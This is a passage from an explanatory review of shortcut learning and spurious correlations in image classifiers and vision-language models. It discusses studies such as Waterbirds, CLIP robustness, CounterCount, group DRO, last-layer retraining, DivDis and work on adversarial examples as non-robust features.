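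Sarridis and colleagues also grouped the UrbanCars pictures by whether the background and the object matched the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both matched, 0.49 when only the background didn't match, 0.25 when only the object didn't, and 0.16 when neither did. They suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps as long as the context is right. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four groups.

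UrbanCars is an imperfect test because its pictures are composites and it has only two possible answers. A model that favours one answer will have low worst-group accuracy regardless of how it uses the background. The result also depends on how the descriptions are worded, since with a different set of 80 templates the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05, still far below the figure for ImageNet.

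Another study, *From What to How* (2025), found that size helped. It collected over 220 failures of CLIP models, including pictures that show something that usually appears with a class but not the class itself. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at ranking real members of a class above such pictures. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. Here, models had to rank a picture containing only the cue below a picture of the real object. In the other study, they had to name an object while two cues pointed to the wrong answer. Neither study found a size at which the shortcuts disappeared.

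### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, kept far more of its accuracy under changed conditions than earlier networks had. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) identified which one made it more robust in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

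Their measure is *effective robustness*. A network that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other tests too, so a raw score on a new test partly reflects ordinary accuracy. To remove this effect, researchers fit a curve β that predicts the score on the new test from the score on ImageNet, using only networks trained on ImageNet. For a model f, effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

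If networks that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on the new test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the number of training pictures (400 million), the kind of pictures, captions in training, written descriptions at test time, and the training loss. Earlier studies had already addressed the number of pictures, finding that training on random subsets of the same collection changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

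To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another with ordinary labels. Both were about as robust as other ImageNet networks and far less robust than CLIP. They then trained a network without text on nearly 15 million Flickr photographs that were known to give a CLIP-style model some extra robustness. Afterwards, they gave it labels for about 11% of the photographs by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and had similar effective robustness. Changing the test descriptions or the training loss made little or no difference.

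That left the kind of images in the training data as the explanation. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use a huge and varied collection that nobody had to label. Consistent with this, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that training only a final layer on ImageNet, with CLIP's image network kept fixed, significantly reduced effective robustness. A narrow training set for the last step was therefore enough to lose much of the benefit. The same study measured how much 89 models depended on typical surroundings and other spurious features in each class. The per-class results had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so quite different models tended to have trouble with the same classes.

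Effective robustness covers every kind of changed condition, including drawings and odd camera angles. It shows that broader data made models fail less when conditions changed, but not which shortcuts they stopped using.

### CLIP's own background cues

CLIP also relies on shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's model on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of the same kinds of bird on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. It did better in its worst group than the ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. CLIP was not trained on that dataset, with its artificial link between birds and backgrounds. Its reliance on backgrounds must have come from ordinary web pictures, in which ducks are usually on water.

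Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in natural photographs. Their test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal and is designed specifically for CLIP and its relatives. According to *SwordBench*, half of the test shows the animals in their usual habitat and the other half against unusual backgrounds. CLIP models did well on the first half and significantly worse on the second, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on the background.

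Two later studies dispute how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) confirms that every CLIP model in the original study lost more than 5 points. But separating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the loss for two of the stronger models, which had lost about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the errors to other differences between the two halves, such as the angle of the photograph, the size of the animal in it, and confusion between similar species. As with the camera traps, natural photographs with an unusual background tend to be unusual in other ways too. The Waterbirds figures are less open to this objection because the experimenters changed the background themselves.

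### How much data, and which data

In the comparison of 194 models, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars still had a correlation of 0.41 with the number of training examples, but almost none with the number of weights. This can be reconciled with the finding that more pictures of the same kind add no effective robustness. Larger collections usually draw on different sources as well, so the correlation could come from quantity, variety or both. Worst-group accuracy also rises when a model becomes better at recognising cars, an improvement that effective robustness is designed to discount.

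CommonPool, a series of unfiltered web collections of different sizes, comes closer to separating the two. Models trained on 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion of its examples had average worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 21.2%, 40.7%, 62.0% and 60.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 3.8%, 23.8%, 54.0% and 74.7%. Both scores rose at first because the models were still learning to recognise objects at all. Between 1 billion and 12.8 billion examples, ImageNet accuracy rose another 21 points while worst-group accuracy did not improve. The averages cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Fang and colleagues' results.

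Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion examples, averaged 78.7% in the worst group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. They attribute this gap of 25 points to curation alone. Their other averages make that hard to accept:

| Training collection | Selection | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
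|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | filtered, with further processing | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | filtered | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| DataComp-1B | filtered | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | unfiltered | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | unfiltered | 75.0% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | balanced by topic | 77.4% | 49.7% |

Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B have the same worst-group average, although those trained on DataComp-1B score 23 points higher on ImageNet. One curated collection, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, did worse than the unfiltered collection used in the comparison. DFNDR-2B beat DFN-2B by 16 points even though both were made with the same kind of filter, so something besides filtering must explain much of the lead. Possible explanations are the extra processing of DFNDR-2B, which its makers call dataset reinforcement, and the models trained on it.

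Curation may help, depending on what the curators select for. Most of these filters keep images that match their captions well. A photograph of a duck on a lake with the caption "duck" passes easily, so the link between ducks and water stays in the data.

### Questions that GPT-4o got wrong

The systems most people use in 2026 are general-purpose models that use words to answer questions about a picture. Nobody can list all the shortcuts in these models' training data, so in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from a model's mistakes.

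The researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged that 1,717 of these errors probably came from a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, a model concludes that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. For each accepted case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

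All 15 models in the study scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original pictures, with the best reaching 37.9%. This is partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had failed, and GPT-4o itself scored 15.3%. The other models' low scores are more informative, because they show that models from different companies made many of the same mistakes. On the generated pictures, the reasoning model o3, which was not used to select the questions, got 50.0% right with the cue present, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions.

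The collection shows that such shortcuts exist in general-purpose models but provides little evidence of how common they are. The 124 cases make up about one in 90 of GPT-4o's errors. That is a minimum, because the filter was strict and missed any cue that neither GPT-4o nor the reviewers suspected. Some cases are also doubtful examples of shortcuts. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for instance, may only be a perception error.

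Yang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on the generated pictures for most of the cases and tested them on cases with other cues. Accuracy on the held-out original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama-3.2-11B. The researchers conclude that training on varied shortcuts can teach models to attend to the whole scene in general. If they are right, broader data would help even with cues that nobody had thought to include.

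The models may instead have learned to avoid whatever answer the most conspicuous cue suggests, since that cue pointed to a wrong answer in every training picture. This rule would also work on new cues, but it would itself be a shortcut. It would do badly on ordinary questions, where the conspicuous cue is usually right, and accuracy on these did fall, from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. Both explanations are consistent with these results. Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced the trade-off, with Qwen scoring 64.8% on the held-out cases and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

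*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of such effects without selecting for failures. It replaces an object in a photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene, then tests whether models can tell that other, unaltered objects are still present. Accuracy on these questions fell from 90.9% to 86.4% for LLaVA-NEXT-8B and from 91.0% to 85.6% for Kimi-VL-A3B. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain some of the drop. The study suggests that newer models may be more susceptible than older ones.

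### Animals with an extra leg

Knowledge can also serve as a shortcut. Dogs have four legs, so a model that recognises a dog can report the number of legs without counting them. This fails only on the rare photograph where the number is unusual.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. Their average accuracy was 2.1% on the animals with an extra leg and 17.05% across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards. Across those seven kinds, 75.7% of all answers would have been right for the familiar version.

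A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision components identified the number of legs 95.26% of the time, so the information was there but the rest of the model did not use it. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that a recognisable scene prompts the familiar answer. Later models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, did similarly badly. Within two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

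Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, applied the same idea more carefully, to newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They mostly kept the numbers small so that counting would be easy. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got 98.9% of the normal ones and 97.5% of the altered ones right, by majority vote. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures they gave the usual number. If the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over more numbers.

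Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. These scores are far above the 2.1% in the 2025 study, but the two studies used different pictures, and the newer one includes changes that are easier to notice than a single extra leg. In the newer study, models missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something missing and 22% to 36% of those with something extra.

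In most of the open model families, larger versions counted more accurately and gave the usual number less often, although Gemma-3 showed the reverse. Vo and colleagues saw the opposite of this general trend in their two families. We can't be sure that the models in a family learned from identical data in either study, so both are less controlled tests of the size claim than the matched sets of CLIP-style models.

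Explicit instructions and reasoning before answering did not solve the problem either. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recalled the usual number by recognising the picture.

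### Simple questions for the newest models

The most recent test of the strongest models, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), is not specifically about shortcuts. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, some in text alone and some with a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each had been answered incorrectly by at least one of a panel of models from earlier in 2026.

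Even so, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, led by GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%. But the five passed an average of only 85.8% of the question groups when passing required answering all four variants correctly on four tries each. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.1% of the groups on mathematics and symbol manipulation at low reasoning effort and 97.5% at high effort, but on vision it only improved from 66.8% to 69.9%.

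Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers of all 18 models, including the weaker ones, by cause. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

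Only that last category is clearly shortcut-like. The familiar answer is right for the usual form of the riddle but wrong when someone changes the condition that matters. These errors made up less than 1% of the 18 models' answers, but few of the questions were altered riddles, so the figure does not show how often a model would give the familiar answer to one. The perceptual errors are harder to interpret. More than half of the counting errors were off by one, which could result from careless counting or from reporting the usual number, such as four legs on a five-legged dog. Distinguishing the two requires a matching picture with the usual number, as in *CounterCount*.

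## What does it take to make a model use the intended feature?

Broader training data changes many things at once, so we can't tell from its benefits how much information a learner was missing. Some researchers instead keep the training data narrow and add something specific, such as a record of each picture's background or correct labels for a few unusual pictures. Their experiments directly test the claim that labelled examples underdetermine the intended concept. If the claim is true, no method should find the concept reliably from those examples alone, and the help a method needs indicates how much information was missing.

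### One dataset, two right answers

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) made the claim precise in *ZIN*, using red and green digits like those in the gradient starvation experiment, again from two sources. The label depends on shape in one version of the task and on colour in the other, with some random errors in both. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources pooled |
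|---|---|---|---|
| Label depends on shape: shape agrees | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label depends on shape: colour agrees | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Label depends on colour: shape agrees | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Label depends on colour: colour agrees | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Once the sources are pooled, each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in one version as in the other, so collecting more digits would not help anyone tell the versions apart. A record of each digit's source is enough to distinguish them, because only the feature that determines the label agrees with the label equally often in both sources. Lin and colleagues call this the invariant feature. They proved that for any pooled dataset of this kind, another process could have produced the same data with a different invariant feature.

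They then tested several methods on digits where the misleading feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was the right feature and 80.1% when colour was. A method called EIIL, which uses a first network to guess the sources, scored 67.2% and 17.8%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier works best in every source. It was given the true sources and scored 66.4% and 84.7%. The methods that weren't given the true sources did well on at most one of the two tasks. Yudkowsky's reversed tank story describes the same situation, with tanks and weather in place of shape and colour.

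The proof shows that no method can succeed without assumptions or additional information, but that information may be easy to get. Lin and colleagues suggest using records of when or where each example was collected. Their method uses these records to divide the data in a way that reveals unstable features, and they prove that it finds the invariant feature under certain conditions.

### Training for the worst group

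When researchers know the shortcut, they can record it for each training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses this record to divide the training set into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead solves

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. In practice, the procedure keeps raising the influence of groups with a high loss while it updates the network.

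The two-weight model of Waterbirds shows why this discourages the shortcut. A matched image has a margin of w₁ + 3w₂ and a mismatched one has a margin of w₁ − 3w₂, where w₁ is the core weight and w₂ is the background weight. The smaller margin is w₁ − 3|w₂|, which for any core weight is largest when the background weight is zero. Ordinary training left the background weight at about 0.49.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training set. If the network fits every training image, its loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst, so there is almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. They therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large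 weights much more heavily than usual. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3%, so the penalty did not help by itself.

After tuning of both methods, the reported worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%, because the background helps with most images. Group DRO also required a label for each of the 4,795 training images saying whether the background was water or land, and someone had to know that the background was what needed labeling.

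### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed far fewer of these records. The last layer of a ResNet-50 is a linear classifier that combines 2,048 numbers, called features, which the earlier layers compute from the picture. Their method changes only this layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
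2. Discard the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed.
3. Take a small set of labelled images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.
4. Compute the features of these images and train a new last layer on them, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.

They repeated the last step ten times with different balanced selections and averaged the resulting weights. With about 500 images to train the new layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. A balanced selection from the original training images worked nearly as well on Waterbirds, at 90.2%, so the method required knowing each image's background but did not require new images.

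Such a small change could work only if the earlier layers already represented the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

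The networks recognised birds about equally well in all three cases once the background was gone. The score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-weight model. The networks had learned the core feature but gave the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the misleading cue. When every bird is on its usual background, both tasks use the same training images and the labels split them the same way. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% for naming the bird and 36.1% for naming the background. Training therefore did not reliably produce either classifier, even though the earlier layers had learned enough for both.

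Much of that knowledge came from earlier training on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%. On CelebA, which is much larger, a network without earlier training still reached 85.0%, so a large enough dataset can teach the core feature despite the shortcut.

A network can fail to learn the intended feature when another feature always matches the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with the images that combine a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, making the photograph the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could recover little more about the photograph than it could from a network trained on digits alone, which gave 61.4%. When the digit matched in 99% of the images, it could recover the photograph almost as well as from a network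 trained without the digits. A few exceptions were therefore enough for the network to learn the photograph feature, though it still relied too much on the digit.

In other cases too, the last layer's weights are only part of the problem. Retraining only that layer on stylised pictures raised the shape bias of an ImageNet network from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

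### Learning both rules and choosing one

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to name the shortcut before training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead lets the network find the competing rules, then asks a person to choose between them. For example, if all the cows in a training set stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a person could label one picture of a cow in the desert to show whether the network should use the animal or the background.

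Their method, DivDis, gives one network two output layers, or heads. Both heads learn to label the training images correctly. The network also receives unlabelled images from the setting where people will use it, and training makes the two heads' answers on these images as statistically independent as possible. It does this by reducing their mutual information,

I = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) ),

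where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the heads' answers and D_KL measures how far their joint distribution is from that of two independent answers. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement could produce a head that always reverses the other's answer, and both would then depend on the same feature. Another term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image.

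A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the head with more correct answers becomes the classifier. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training set. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two independently trained networks. With four labels, it did better than last-layer retraining or ordinary training with 128 additional labelled images. For the digits paired with cars and trucks, one label was enough to choose the better head. A person could also choose it from a heatmap of a single training image, because one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph.

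Choosing between two rules takes only one yes-or-no answer, so a single label can be enough. Most of the information that DivDis adds comes from the unlabelled images, which include birds on the wrong background. Without such images, the two heads would have no examples on which to give different answers.

### Smiles and the word "HAPPY"

Stuart Armstrong's company Aligned AI released a test of this kind, HappyFaces, in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read the word or to recognise the expression. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression, and the pictures where the two conflict are not marked. An algorithm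 has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression.

The test set has equal numbers of the four combinations of word and expression, and the score averages over both tasks. A score of 75% means little, because two copies of a perfect word reader would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures in which word and expression conflict, and a lower rate makes the task harder. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its own, then unpublished, method at a mix rate of 10%. Averaged over mix rates from 0% to 30%, the best result was 90.3%. DivDis works best when word and expression conflict in about half the pictures, because two rules that usually agree are not independent.

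These results show that an algorithm can separate a smile from another cue without labels for the conflicting pictures. But the designers chose only two cues and put them in different parts of the picture. A commenter pointed out that anyone could crop the picture to isolate the face. The reply was that this would be cheating because it uses a person's knowledge of the features. Another commenter countered that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include that kind of knowledge.

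Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, developed a method for data with few conflicts. It finds the unlabelled images on which two heads disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently only on those. The user must set a minimum mix rate. Across six datasets, a minimum of 10% gave the best results of any method when the true rate was 10%, but accuracy fell as the true rate rose. A minimum of 50% gave the best results at true rates of 50% or more and poor results below that. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate from the unlabelled data, but choosing the intended rule still takes a few labels. They also assume that human concepts have few borderline cases, an assumption that the labelled examples cannot confirm.

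Finding rival rules is becoming easier. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) starts from one trained network and searches, without retraining it, for variants that are about as accurate but give different answers. But a collection of rivals may still leave out the intended rule. In experiments on Waterbirds and another dataset, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that producing more rules did not solve the problem.

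### Where methods without group labels get their information

Several methods work without labels for the shortcut in the training set. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Learning from Failure also uses one network's mistakes to train another. Both assume that the first network relies on the shortcut, so that its mistakes are the examples where the shortcut fails. This assumption replaces the labels in identifying which feature to avoid. If the first network had learned the intended feature, the second would learn to avoid that feature instead.

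Developers have also used group labels to choose settings such as the length of training. Lee and colleagues chose settings for Waterbirds either by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy, which doesn't. They then compared the worst-group accuracy that resulted from each method.

| Method | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|
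| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |

When their settings were chosen without group labels, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure lost most or all of their advantage over ordinary training. DivDis kept most of its accuracy on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it reached only 55.0%, whether or not group labels were used to choose its settings.

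*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, which trains a model to report an object less often from the background alone while still recognising the object itself. One version uses annotated outlines of objects to separate them from their surroundings. In another, a language model proposes things that often appear with the object, and an image detector finds them in the pictures. PURGE reduced false reports of objects in several models, including Qwen3.5-9B. Nobody has to list the cues by hand, but the second version covers only cues that the language model proposes and the detector can find, so it would probably miss cues such as compression traces in JPEG files.

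### Several sources and no named shortcut

Developers can also collect examples from several sources and hope that unintended cues vary between them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods designed for such data with ordinary training. The researchers trained 45,900 networks using seven image collections, including camera-trap pictures from different locations, and always tested each network on a source it had not seen. No method improved on the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. When they chose settings using the training sources, Group DRO, with each source as a group, averaged 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training.

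Its success on Waterbirds therefore depended on having the right groups. A record of where a picture came from is less specific than a record of whether the background matched the bird, and a cue that works in every training source may still fail in a new one. The comparison doesn't show that these methods can never help, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim it does. On coloured digits, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the settings were chosen using labelled examples from the test source. When they were chosen using only the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could use the intended feature, but the training sources alone weren't enough to find the settings that made it do so. Each method relies on an assumption about what stays the same in new data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions "untestable".

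The model therefore does need extra information, but a small amount can be enough once someone knows the shortcut. Around 500 balanced images corrected a classifier that had learned from thousands of misleading ones, and a single label could be enough to choose between two rules that had already been learned. Unknown shortcuts are harder to correct, and listing every possible cue soon becomes impractical. Waterbirds has only four groups, but each additional cue with two values doubles the number. With ten such cues in total, including the background, there would be 2,048 groups for 4,795 training images, and many groups would probably be empty.

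Methods that learn several rules don't need the list, but they do need pictures on which the rules disagree. An ordinary collection of unlabelled photographs would contain frowning people and perhaps drawings of smiley faces, but no molecular smiley faces. The HappyFaces team hoped eventually to need only one conflicting picture, or even one the machine had predicted, so that it could request a label before such a case arose.

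## Are shortcuts mistakes, or real patterns that people do not use?

In PASCAL VOC, a photograph with a source tag in the corner was likely to show a horse. In the pneumonia study, an X-ray from Mount Sinai was more likely to have a pneumonia label than one from the NIH. A network that uses such a cue has learned something true about its data, and using the cue is a mistake only relative to what the network's makers wanted.

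If shortcuts were errors in learning, better training methods would gradually remove them, but if they are real patterns, a better learner may learn them more accurately. Treating them as real patterns makes the networks look less stupid, but it also removes a reason to expect the mismatch to disappear as learning improves. Some real patterns hold more widely than others. Ducks are usually on water everywhere, whereas the horse tag reflected a practice on one photo-sharing website.

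### Rats and exams

Animals also learn cues that nobody meant to teach them. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Their skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. The story is better sourced than the tank legend but is still an anecdote. Nicholas Rawlins told it to one member of the team in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

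"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the human example of a student who memorizes a chapter and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the history. The students are invented, but education researchers have found that this kind of "surface learning" helps on typical multiple-choice exams.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest from such cases that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. The underdetermination claim applies to rewards as well as labels, so it covers rats and students as much as networks. But two examples can't show how often animals or people take shortcuts, and some learners may rely on them more than others. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but that people lose much less accuracy than networks when those surroundings are missing.

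### Patterns too faint to see

People can notice a tag or smell paint once they know about it. Networks also use patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) gives the well-known case of a picture of a panda that a network labeled a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change that people could not detect. To find such a change, a program works out how the network's loss depends on each pixel, then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It usually repeats this several times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The altered picture often fools other networks too, even into giving the same wrong answer.

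Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples can come from real patterns. Many researchers had treated them as flaws, caused for instance by a network fitting random quirks of its training set. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of image x, scaled to average zero. The feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and so helps predict the label. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*.

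A feature can be both very predictive and very fragile, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In one class, each number is on average 0.01 above or below its usual value, following a fixed pattern, and in the other class the pattern is reversed. Random variation of about 0.2 in each number hides the pattern from the eye. Adding up the differences from the usual values, with signs chosen to match the first class's pattern, gives a total of about +31 for that class and −31 for the other. The total's random variation is only about 11, because independent variations mostly cancel, so it identifies the class about 99.7% of the time. But changing every number by 0.02 against the pattern, which is too little to see, reverses the answer just as reliably. Numbers in real images are not independent, so the example only shows that such features are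 possible.

To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training photograph, then alter the photograph slightly until the network reports that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the wrong class. A dog that the network now calls a cat gets the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
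4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet networks trained on it classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine broad classes from ImageNet.

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet classes |
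|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The fixed rule is the stricter test because it gives every dog, for example, the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would get nearly every ordinary dog wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned largely from the faint changes, and those changes must resemble something in unaltered photographs.

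Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The result extends the mismatch claim to cues that people cannot find by looking at the training pictures.

### What the experiment leaves open

The version with random labels is weaker evidence than its higher score suggests. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear classifier on the same altered pictures but let it use only robust features. It still got 23.5% of ordinary photographs right, so the alterations had added faint traces of visible features too. The same test on the version with the fixed rule gave 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of that version's score.

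Preetum Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a broader objection by making adversarial examples that contain no usable pattern. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. The changes worked on the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but on a newly trained network they produced the wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When he repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with his pictures, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary adversarial examples.

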